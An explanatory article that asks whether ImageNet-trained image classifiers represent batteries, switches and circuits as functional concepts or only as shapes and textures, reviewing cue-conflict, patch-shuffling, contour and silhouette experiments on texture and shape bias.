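# Do image classifiers represent batteries, circuits and switches, or only shapes and textures?

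## What it would take to represent a battery or a switch

An image classifier is a program that scores an image against a fixed list of class names, such as "goldfish", "teapot" or "switch", and answers with the highest-scoring name. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute many intermediate numbers before producing the scores, and many researchers have tried to work out what those numbers stand for.

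Looks are enough to identify members of some classes, since an animal with a zebra's coat and outline is a zebra. Batteries, switches and electrical circuits are harder cases. A battery is defined by its ability to drive a current, which a photograph does not show. A classifier might name batteries correctly because it has learned a few typical looks, or because it has learned something closer to the concept, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs could be much the same either way. No published experiment appears to have tested which explanation is right using batteries, switches and electrical circuits. The existing evidence concerns other objects, and how much of it applies to these three depends on distinctions that are easy to miss.

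### From pixels to a class name

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each point of a grayscale image has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image consists of three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each containing many units. A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as turning negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer has one unit per class.

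The weights start out random. During training, the network receives an image that people have labelled and produces a score *z* for every class. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(*z*ₖ), for each class *k*, by the sum of exp(*z*) over all classes. The loss, which measures error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the labelled class. If a photograph is labelled "switch" and the network gives "switch" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The training program calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this with more images, usually passing through the whole collection many times. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

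A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activations, responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of many units. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz describes the standard account of how features build up, which he treats as needing to be checked. On this account, in a network that classifies animals, early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers detect fur or body parts such as eyes and ears, and the final layer combines these into cats, dogs and cows.

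Two designs dominate image classification. One is the convolutional network (CNN), in which each layer applies a set of small filters at every position in its input. A filter might cover 3 × 3 pixels, with weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On an even surface, the products of the weights and pixel values add up to zero. Where a dark area on the left meets a bright one on the right, the output is large, so the filter detects one kind of vertical edge. A filter lets through whatever matches its stored pattern, which is why people in machine learning call filters feature detectors, as Hawley explains in *Noticing a Pattern*. If every layer uses 3 × 3 filters and moves them one pixel at a time, a unit in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 area of the image, a unit in the second on 5 × 5 and a unit in the third on 7 × 7. Only later layers can therefore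 represent relations between distant parts of an object.

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. How much information one patch receives from another depends on what both contain. Patches showing the two ends of a battery can therefore affect each other's activations from the first layer, but whether the network uses the arrangement of the two ends depends on training.

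### Things that share a job but not a look

An AA cell is a metal-capped cylinder with a small nub at one end. A coin cell is a flat disc, and a car battery is a heavy plastic box with two lead posts. All of them hold chemicals whose reaction can drive a current through a circuit from one terminal to the other. A lipstick in its case has roughly the size, outline and sheen of an AA cell but produces no current. The AA cell is closer to the lipstick than to the car battery by most measures of visual likeness, but the concept of a battery includes the car battery and excludes the lipstick.

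Switches pose a milder form of the same problem. A toggle switch has a lever, a rocker switch has a tilting plate, and a slide switch has a knob that slides in a groove, but each opens or closes a path for current.

An electrical circuit is further still from appearance, because it is a relation among parts. Put a cell, a bulb and two wires on a table and join them in a loop. Lift one wire a millimetre off its terminal and there is no longer a closed circuit, though hardly a pixel has changed. Spread the joined parts over the whole table and the circuit is the same as before, though the picture is quite different. (Researchers also use "circuit" for a set of connected units inside a neural network. "Network circuit" is the safer name for that.)

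### What the ImageNet labels contain

Most of the classifiers in this research learned from ImageNet, an image collection that Deng, Dong and colleagues built on WordNet (*ImageNet*, 2009). WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and defines each set. The usual training set is a smaller selection from ImageNet, made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this selection, which has 1,000 classes and one label per image. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* lists all the classes and gives the number of training images as 1,281,167.

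The ImageNet-1k class list includes switches (class 844, "switch, electric switch, electrical switch") and lipstick (class 629), but not batteries or electrical circuits. A classifier trained on these classes has no correct label for a photograph of an AA cell, and its training never penalised it for treating cells and lipsticks alike. The list also includes battery-powered devices, such as remote controls and digital watches, but their batteries are normally hidden.

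The switch class is defined by function. ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2* lists it under WordNet number 04372370, which the University of Hamburg's *Synset omw.4372370-n* defines as a control device "for making or breaking or changing the connections in a circuit". Open English WordNet has the same wording, which doesn't mention shape, size or colour. The sub-kinds are also defined largely by use or manner of operation. In the online dictionary entry *electric switch*, from Hyperdic, a push button is a switch operated by pressing, a selector is used to choose among alternatives, and a cutout interrupts an electric circuit when there is an overload.

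Very little of this reaches the network. To fill a class, Deng and colleagues entered its synonyms into image search engines and paid online workers to check the results. The workers saw the definition and a link to Wikipedia, and an image went into the class only if a convincing majority voted for it. So people who knew what a switch does chose the pictures, but the network received only the pictures and a class number. Räz describes this gap using a distinction that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, between a concept's meaning and its extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it. In these terms, a network trains on part of an extension. Deng and colleagues also noted that some of their categories are hard to illustrate at all. Their example was "two-year-old horse", and "charged battery" would be another.

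From class 844, a network can learn any visual regularity that the class's pictures share and the other 999 classes lack. Russakovsky and colleagues did not divide classes into sub-kinds, so toggles and rockers share a label, and training on that label encourages the network to group objects that look different but do the same job. But the network could label them equally well by learning a list of separate appearances, such as a lever on a metal plate or a tilting white rectangle. The wall behind the switch may also help. The competition's organisers added the task of locating the object in 2011 to test whether programs had learned the appearance of the object itself rather than its surroundings. They also chose the classes so that none includes another, which means there is no "electrical device" label that would be correct for both a switch and a modem.

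Networks can learn to detect objects that they weren't given labels for. Räz cites work by Bau and colleagues in which a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars developed an aeroplane detector without any aeroplane labels. He cautions that what people see as an aeroplane detector may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A detector for shiny tubes might respond to both an AA cell and a lipstick.

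### Levels from texture to function

Between the surface of a battery and its job there are several things that a network might represent.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Repeated fine surface detail that stays the same when pieces of the surface change places | The brushed metal of a cell's casing |
| Local shape | Contours and edges within a small region | The nub on an AA cell, the tip of a toggle's lever |
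| Configural shape | The arrangement of parts over the whole object | A nub centred on the end of a long cylinder |
| Semantic category | Objects of the same kind, even where they look different | Dogs of every breed |
| Functional category | A semantic category whose members belong together because of what they do or what people use them for | Toggle, rocker and slide switches |

Texture, local shape and configural shape are properties of a single picture. The two sorts of category group pictures together, and a network can often get the grouping right from the visual properties alone, since most switches look like some other switch. Configural shape comes closest to representing an electrical circuit but doesn't fully capture it, because the layout of the parts on the table can change completely while their connections stay the same.

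### Readable, used, carried over

"The network represents switches" can mean at least three things, and researchers often report a result that supports one of them as if it supported the others.

Representing a battery can mean that information about whether an image shows a battery is readable from the network's activations. Experimenters test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. They record a layer's activations *a* for photographs of batteries and of other things, then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w* · *a* + *b* positive for the batteries and negative for the rest. If the rule holds on new photographs, that layer contains information that separates the two sets. Räz discusses a well-known method of this type, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), by Kim and colleagues. The user supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples,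 and the vector at right angles to the boundary between their activations stands for the concept.

His main worry about it is that a set of examples does not settle which concept they are examples of. If all the batteries are AA cells and the counterexamples are random photographs, the probe may have found small metallic cylinders. Adding coin cells and car batteries to the examples, and lipsticks to the counterexamples, would make the test much better. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because this kind of probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract.

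Whether the network uses the information for its answer is a separate question, because activations can carry information that makes no difference to the class scores. The colour of the background, for example, might be readable but irrelevant. TCAV provides somewhat more evidence than a probe alone, since it also measures how well the concept's vector lines up with that of a class. Experiments that remove information provide stronger evidence. An experimenter can cut up the images and shuffle the pieces, which destroys the arrangement and keeps much of the texture. The resulting loss of accuracy is the model's feature reliance. An experimenter can also erase the direction that a probe has found inside the network and check whether the score for "switch" falls further than it does when a random direction is erased. Both procedures can mislead. Shuffled pictures are unlike anything in the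 training data, so part of the loss may come from their oddity, and a network with two cues for the same class may lose almost nothing when one is removed.

The most important requirement for representing function is that the representation carries over to objects unlike those in training. One could test this by training a classifier on toggle and rocker switches, holding out every slide switch, and then showing it slide switches. A classifier that has learned only a list of appearances should fail unless the new switch resembles one on the list. This exception makes a success hard to interpret, because the classifier could recognize a slide switch from a familiar white wall plate. A classifier trained on ImageNet is also harder to test this way, because its pictures came from web searches and the experimenter did not choose which switches to hold out.

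None of these claims follows from another, and high accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't establish any of them for function. Räz argues more generally that a model can predict well without adequately representing its subject. A persuasive case that a network represents batteries as batteries would need to show that the same information passes all three tests. That information would have to be readable across cells that look nothing alike, be needed for the network's answer, and correctly identify an unfamiliar type of battery while excluding the lipstick.

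### Why alignment researchers ask

AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some of its plans depend on whether networks form concepts that people would recognise, which AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* calls an open question. Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they do. It holds that most human concepts summarise some chunk of the world, keeping the information relevant "far away" from it, and that a wide range of learning systems will converge on approximately the same concepts. His research plan, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of predicting a sled's speed from a short summary of a very complicated system.

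Another essay on the hypothesis, *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, uses Ohm's law as one of its examples. The law, *V* = *IR* (voltage equals current times resistance), leaves out the position of every molecule and the shape of every wire, but it can still be used to predict how an electrical circuit will behave. By that standard, "battery" is a very good candidate for a natural abstraction, because a voltage and an internal resistance cover most of what matters to whatever the battery is connected to. But which summary is worth keeping depends on what the learner has to predict. An engineer predicting currents needs the voltage, but it makes no difference to which of 1,000 names goes with a photograph, which is what an ImageNet classifier predicts. Finding that such a classifier represents only appearances would therefore be weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the same finding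 in a system that had learned from working electrical circuits.

The essay does treat one finding about image classifiers, their texture bias, as apparent evidence against convergence. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a classifier with texture bias tends to choose the texture's class, while people usually choose the shape's, which is called shape bias. The essay replies that human vision developed on moving scenes whereas classifiers learn from still images, so the difference may come from the data and the architecture rather than from a lack of natural concepts to find. How strongly texture bias counts against convergence depends on how large the bias is and whether it persists when the training changes.

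## Texture bias and how far it goes

Until about 2018, the usual account of CNNs was that they recognise objects by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed that CNNs rely more on texture than on an object's overall shape. Some earlier results had suggested this. CNNs could still classify pictures after researchers had destroyed the overall layout, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's outline but lose its surface. The experiment that made the case famous used pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

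### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, bottle, clock and knife. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur that filled the frame. Many manufactured things have no distinctive surface, so the team often used a picture of many copies of the object instead, such as bottles side by side. A battery texture made this way would be a tray of batteries. The team kept only objects and textures that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly.

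They then combined the two sets by style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the manner of another. A program passes both pictures through a trained CNN. From the object photograph it records a layer's activations at every position, which preserves the layout. From the texture image it records only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over the whole picture:

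*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) *F*ⱼ(*p*)

Here *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the activation of filter *i* at position *p*. *G* sums over all positions, so it doesn't record where anything was. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its activations are close to the object's and its *G* is close to the texture's. One result was a cat's outline covered in elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, classified it as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

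The team made 1,280 such images and showed them to people and the CNNs. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The team told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, *n*ₛ, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture:

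shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith later tested a ResNet-50 on these images in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They found that 11.7% of its answers matched the shape, 48.4% matched the texture and the other 39.9% matched neither. Shape bias is the shape share of the answers that matched either one, so here it is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

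In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet, an early CNN, had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

They had also tested pictures whose shape and texture did not conflict. The CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because the drawing is unlike anything in its training data, and the team used style transfer partly to avoid this problem.

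Finally, they changed the training data by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture could therefore rely mainly on shape or on texture, depending on its training data.

### What small patches are enough for

Training does little to push a network to learn the overall shape of objects if it can label ImageNet pictures without it. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNets, which show how well a classifier can do without using overall shape. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that scores each small square patch of an image separately and averages the scores, so the positions of the patches don't affect the answer.

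Geirhos and colleagues report the top-5 accuracy of three BagNets, which is the share of pictures whose labelled class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The figures they report for repainted pictures come from networks trained on repainted pictures.

| Network | Largest patch, in pixels | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-5 accuracy, ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy, repainted ImageNet |
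|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 92.9% | 79.0% |

In a photograph where a light switch fills the frame, a 9 × 9 pixel patch would show a bit of blank plate or part of a screw head. A classifier that used only patches of this size still ranked the labelled class in its top five 70% of the time. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned what whole objects look like.

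BagNets show that small patches can be enough to classify an image, but an ordinary ResNet-50 has the whole image available and may use more of it. They also don't show that texture is enough, because a 33 × 33 pixel patch could contain a local shape, such as the tip of a toggle's lever or the nub on a small battery.

### Where the bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, labeled by either shape or texture, and compared how much data and training each task needed. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. Since both the "shape" and the "texture" are letters, neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately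 as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter. Convolution doesn't prevent a network from learning shape, so the preference for texture must come mostly from training on ImageNet.

Random cropping, a routine step in training, is part of the cause. Each time a picture comes up, the program cuts out a random piece covering 8% to 100% of the area and enlarges it to full size. A crop from a photograph of a light switch might contain half of the lever and one corner of the plate, but it would still be labelled "switch". Cropping usually preserves an object's surface but often not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four CNNs they tested, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, from 76.6% to 70.7% in ResNet-50.

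Changing the appearance of the training pictures had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours, then added blur and noise, then limited the crops to at least 64% of the picture, and finally made the distortions more frequent and trained for longer. Each change increased the shape bias, which reached 62.2%. The share of answers that matched the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the bias did not rise only because there were fewer texture answers. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also improved, from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell to 71.1%.

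These results support the natural abstraction essay's suggestion that the difference between people and classifiers may come from training data. They don't fully establish it, because 62.2% is still well below the human figure.

Changing the architecture or the training objective had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues also found that they could extract more information about shape from a CNN's later layers than the network used in its answers.

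A preference for texture can help a classifier. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary CNN with one whose filters covered a wider area, which favours shape, retraining only the final layer of each. The shape-biased network scored slightly higher on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much lower on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines but different coats. Sawada and colleagues still call texture bias inherent to the convolutional architecture, which is hard to reconcile with the Navon results.

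### Bias is not the same as reliance

A cue-conflict test measures which cue determines a network's classification when two disagree, not how much the network depends on either cue in ordinary photographs. Suppose a classifier recognises switches by the outline of the lever and the sheen of the plate, and gives the sheen slightly more weight. If it also favours texture slightly for other classes, it will label any picture that combines a switch's outline with orange peel "orange", and its shape bias will be zero. But it might still recognise a switch by its lever in an ordinary photograph with the sheen removed, which would mean that it relies very little on texture despite its complete texture bias.

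Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that researchers had drawn conclusions about reliance from an experiment on bias. They also found three faults in the design of that experiment:

- The texture cues contained more than texture. They brought colour and local shape with them, so that a boat covered in "chair texture" also has recognisable pieces of chair on it.
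- Style transfer put the texture over the background as well as the object. In a picture of an aeroplane with clock texture, there is clock everywhere and an aeroplane only in the middle. CNNs combine evidence from all positions, which gives the texture an advantage.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

Local shape is probably worst confused with texture in images of manufactured objects. A tray of batteries contains dozens of nubs and rims, which are local shapes, but a network that used them to classify the image as "battery" would be counted as recognising a texture.

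Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time in 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and measured how much accuracy was left. They suppressed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

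Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from written names instead of icons. A network's answer counted as correct if the ImageNet classes in the right category had a combined probability above 0.5. The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, for people and for some of the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested.

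| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
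| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin (a transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, but little more than a quarter when the 6 × 6 shuffle broke up local shape. Better training more than doubled the share it kept after shuffling, without a change of architecture. The ViT did about as well as the better-trained ResNet-50, so these results don't suggest that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, came closest to people. Modern training did not help MobileNetV3, however.

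One comparison in the table gives some support to Geirhos and colleagues' earlier claim that texture matters more to CNNs than *global* shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy when images had no texture than when their 3 × 3 tiles were shuffled. The main change is in the status of local shape, which tests with cue-conflict images had often counted as texture.

Burgert and colleagues found that the features a network relies on also depend on the subject matter of its training images. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. This makes sense if networks use whatever features separate the classes.

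### How well the suppression results hold up

The 79.5% and 27.6% figures are hard to compare, mainly because the two alterations were not equally strong. When Burgert and colleagues checked their methods, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, measured by fine detail and local variation in brightness, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, measured by edges. A stronger filter would probably have lowered accuracy further, though it would also have damaged the edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some texture remains after filtering.

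The pictures were also mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain several cues that each point to the right answer, so losing one would do less harm than usual. The team also ran the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where average relative accuracy was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of classes, but suppressing texture now removed 38% of the original accuracy, up from about 20%. The narrower classes may be partly responsible, since a network can distinguish a dog from a truck without using the coat's texture but may need it to identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever, one of the classes with unusually high reliance on texture. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among those with unusually low reliance on local shape.

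Twenty participants are too small a sample to show much about how people differ from one another, but the gap of almost 49 percentage points between people and the basic ResNet-50 under the 6 × 6 shuffle is far larger than the sampling error. Counting the most probable category as the answer even when its probability is below 0.5 narrows the gap modestly, raising the ResNet-50's figure from 28% to 36%.

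Shuffling tiles also creates false edges wherever two tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders from shuffled pictures and laid them over the unshuffled originals. With an 8 × 8 grid, the borders alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy, while shuffling reduced it to 6.9%. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 80.9% and 54.8%. The team rightly concludes that false edges alone do not explain the result, but in the basic ResNet-50 they caused nearly half as much loss of accuracy as shuffling did. Some of that loss may have come from the borders interrupting real contours. ConvNeXt V2 was much less sensitive to the borders, keeping 91.1% of its accuracy with the 8 × 8 borders and 34.7% with the tiles shuffled. The 6 × 6 grid, which produced the best-known figures, had no such control.

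Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement with earlier work. Burgert and colleagues appear to have trained their basic ResNet-50 on crops covering at least 30% of each picture, while the usual minimum is 8%. Hermann and colleagues had found that texture bias decreases as the minimum crop gets larger, so this network may have had a weaker texture bias than one trained with the usual minimum.

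In a picture 224 pixels wide, the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels across and those of a 6 × 6 grid about 37. The drop from 83% to 28% therefore comes from losing structure roughly between those two sizes, plus the extra false edges. If a light switch fills the frame, a 75-pixel tile could hold the whole lever and a 37-pixel tile only half of it. BagNet-33 works with patches slightly smaller than the 37-pixel tiles, so much of what it uses would survive a 6 × 6 shuffle. The basic ResNet-50 failed on most pictures shuffled this way, which suggests that it does not classify the way a BagNet does.

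### Testing shape and texture separately

The REFINED-BIAS benchmark uses neither mixed nor shuffled images. Before building it, Kim, Lee and colleagues checked whether people could recognize the cues in the original cue-conflict images (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026). They asked 22 participants to name both the shape and the texture in each image. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time.

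They also agreed poorly with one another about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters from 0 for chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. This casts doubt on the human shape bias of 95.9%. Some people in the original experiment may have chosen the shape because they could not identify the texture.

For their own benchmark, Kim and colleagues chose ten kinds of object that are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 pictures of each. The shape pictures show the object's contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. Sixty-six people named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, with kappas of 0.98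 and 0.80.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the scoring. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They instead score each cue separately, using the rank of the correct label among all the network's possible answers. A correct label ranked first scores 1, second 1/2 and hundredth 1/100. A network's shape sensitivity is its average score over all shape pictures, and texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. The table compares some of these scores with the same networks' shape bias on the older images.

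| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias, cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

Modern training made ResNet-50 much better at recognising contours, but its shape bias on the cue-conflict images hardly changed. Strong adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images, raised the shape bias to 74% but made the network worse at recognising both shape and texture. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has become better at recognising shape.

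Kim and colleagues agree with Burgert and colleagues that modern training helps. Burgert and colleagues' better-trained ResNet-50 coped much better with shuffled tiles. Because one group tested networks on bare contours and the other on broken-up photographs, the agreement is unlikely to be a side effect of either method. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches recognises textures very well and contour drawings poorly, so the basic ResNet-50's score of 0.56 on contours suggests that it combines information over longer distances. Among the CNNs in the study, shape sensitivity generally rose with the size of the area that a unit can depend on, though these networks also differ in other ways.

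The benchmark also has weaknesses. The basic ResNet-50's near-equal scores for shape and texture come from different objects, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture, so they do not mean that it gives the two equal weight in a photograph. Kim and colleagues chose classes with one very distinctive cue, and when they tried classes with less distinctive cues, most of the expected differences between training methods were no longer statistically significant. A light switch, with its plain plastic surface and nearly rectangular outline, might well belong with the less distinctive classes. Kim and colleagues also judged the benchmark partly by whether it showed more preference for shape after training meant to produce one, which assumes that such training works. They criticized Burgert and colleagues' method by the same standard, so that criticism depends on the same assumption.

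Recognising the benchmark's contour drawings shows that a network can use shape when nothing else is available, but not how much it depends on shape in a photograph. Suppression experiments test that dependence.

### What "texture-biased" can still mean

When style transfer puts the texture of one object on the shape of another, most ordinary CNNs trained on ImageNet classify the image by its texture. Several groups have measured this effect, and in this sense the original finding stands. It helps predict mistakes on objects with misleading surfaces. For example, such a network might misclassify a plush toy shaped like an AA cell or a light switch with a wood-grain plate.

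The evidence now suggests that CNNs recognise most ImageNet classes mainly by contours and parts of moderate size. Texture is a substantial second cue, and its importance depends on the class. The term "texture bias" is misleading if it means that CNNs recognise ordinary objects mainly by texture, or that convolution forces them to. Training can greatly change how much a network relies on each cue, so texture bias is also weak evidence against the idea that different learning systems converge on similar concepts.

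A classifier that relies on local shape comes a little closer to representing the parts of a switch, but not what makes it a switch. Toggles, rockers and slide switches have few local contours in common. Every test described here would give the same results for a network that had learned only a list of separate appearances as for one that had learned something that unites them. Different kinds of objects can also share local contours. A short lever on a plate could be a switch or a coat hook, and the nub on the end of an AA cell looks much like the top of some bottles.

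Burgert and colleagues analyzed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including switch, but do not list switch among the unusual ones. Even a detailed result for switch would show only which visual information the label depends on, not whether that information carries over to an unfamiliar kind of switch.

Electrical circuits are harder for classifiers to represent. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a 3 × 3 shuffle, so it could usually name an object whose main parts were in the wrong places. This matters little for recognising a dog or a truck, but a classifier with the same tolerance could give the same answer for a cell, a bulb and two wires whether or not they form a closed loop. Shuffling tiles is a crude test of whether a classifier uses the arrangement of parts. Object anagrams, which arrange one set of pieces into pictures of different objects, test this more directly.

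## Whether models use the arrangement of parts

Before object anagrams existed, researchers tested whether networks use the arrangement of parts mostly with silhouettes and outlines, which have no surface texture. For several years, it appeared that networks did not use it. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) cut up silhouettes and reassembled the pieces in the wrong arrangement. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while CNNs gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When the silhouettes instead had a saw-tooth edge, which disrupts the local contours but keeps the overall shape, people recognized them easily and the networks failed.

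### Circles made of corners

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, then reduced the problem to telling circles from squares. They took AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with two units, one for each shape. They retrained it with 16,000 white outlines of different sizes, setting aside a fifth of them for checking. The error rate on the outlines set aside was 1.7% when only the last layer's weights could change, which meant the network had to use features it had learned from photographs, and 1.0% when all the weights could change.

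A circle differs from a square both in its overall form and in each small stretch of its contour, which is curved and has no corners. To separate the two cues, the team drew four squares whose sides were chains of half-circles and four circles whose edges were chains of corners. Both versions of AlexNet classified all four squares as circles and the two large circles as squares. Their answers matched the overall form only for the two small circles.

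Like the cue-conflict images, these figures show which cue the network preferred, not whether it could use the other. The team therefore retrained AlexNet on circles and squares built from straight lines, squiggles, clouds and stars. Both shapes now contained the same elements, so the network could not tell them apart by the elements alone. AlexNet learned this task almost perfectly and classified six of the eight test figures by overall form. VGG-19, a deeper CNN, classified four that way.

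Two further tests made the improvement look less impressive. The team broke four of the figures into disconnected fragments, and AlexNet gave the same answers with about the same confidence. It also classified a circle made of fewer, larger corners as a square, with a probability of 84.6%. Baker and colleagues concluded that the retrained network relied on larger filters, which smooth over a cloud or a star and respond to the curve of longer stretches of contour. The network still did not detect how those stretches fitted together.

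That explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from only four fragmented figures, and with only two answers available, a broken circle may still be more like a circle than a square. In another test, the team placed short lines at random angles along a circle or a square. They report an accuracy of 59.3%, but their counts (1,350 of 1,369 circles and 59 of 1,369 squares) give 51.5%. Either way, the network classified nearly everything as a circle. So did a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, so it is hard to say what that network had learned about overall form.

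### Animals cut in half

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used silhouettes again, this time of animals. In one condition, they cut each silhouette in half and moved the halves apart. In the other, which they called "Frankenstein", they flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A Frankenstein bear might have its head facing left and its feet pointing right, but nearly all of its local contours would be intact. Jarvers and Neumann (2023) describe this design in a review of the research, *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*.

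People did worse with both kinds of altered silhouette. The networks did worse when the halves were apart, which adds a straight cut edge to each half, but they recognised Frankenstein animals as well as normal ones. This was true of ordinary CNNs, a CNN with feedback connections, a ResNet trained on repainted pictures and vision transformers. Turning the silhouettes upside down also made the task harder for people, but less so for Frankenstein animals than for normal ones. This difference, which the networks did not show, suggests that people had been using the whole figure when it was upright and intact.

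The Frankenstein test is better than the test with circles and squares because it measures what a network loses when the arrangement changes. But it only works for lopsided shapes. An AA cell standing on end is symmetrical, so flipping its top half from left to right would not change its outline.

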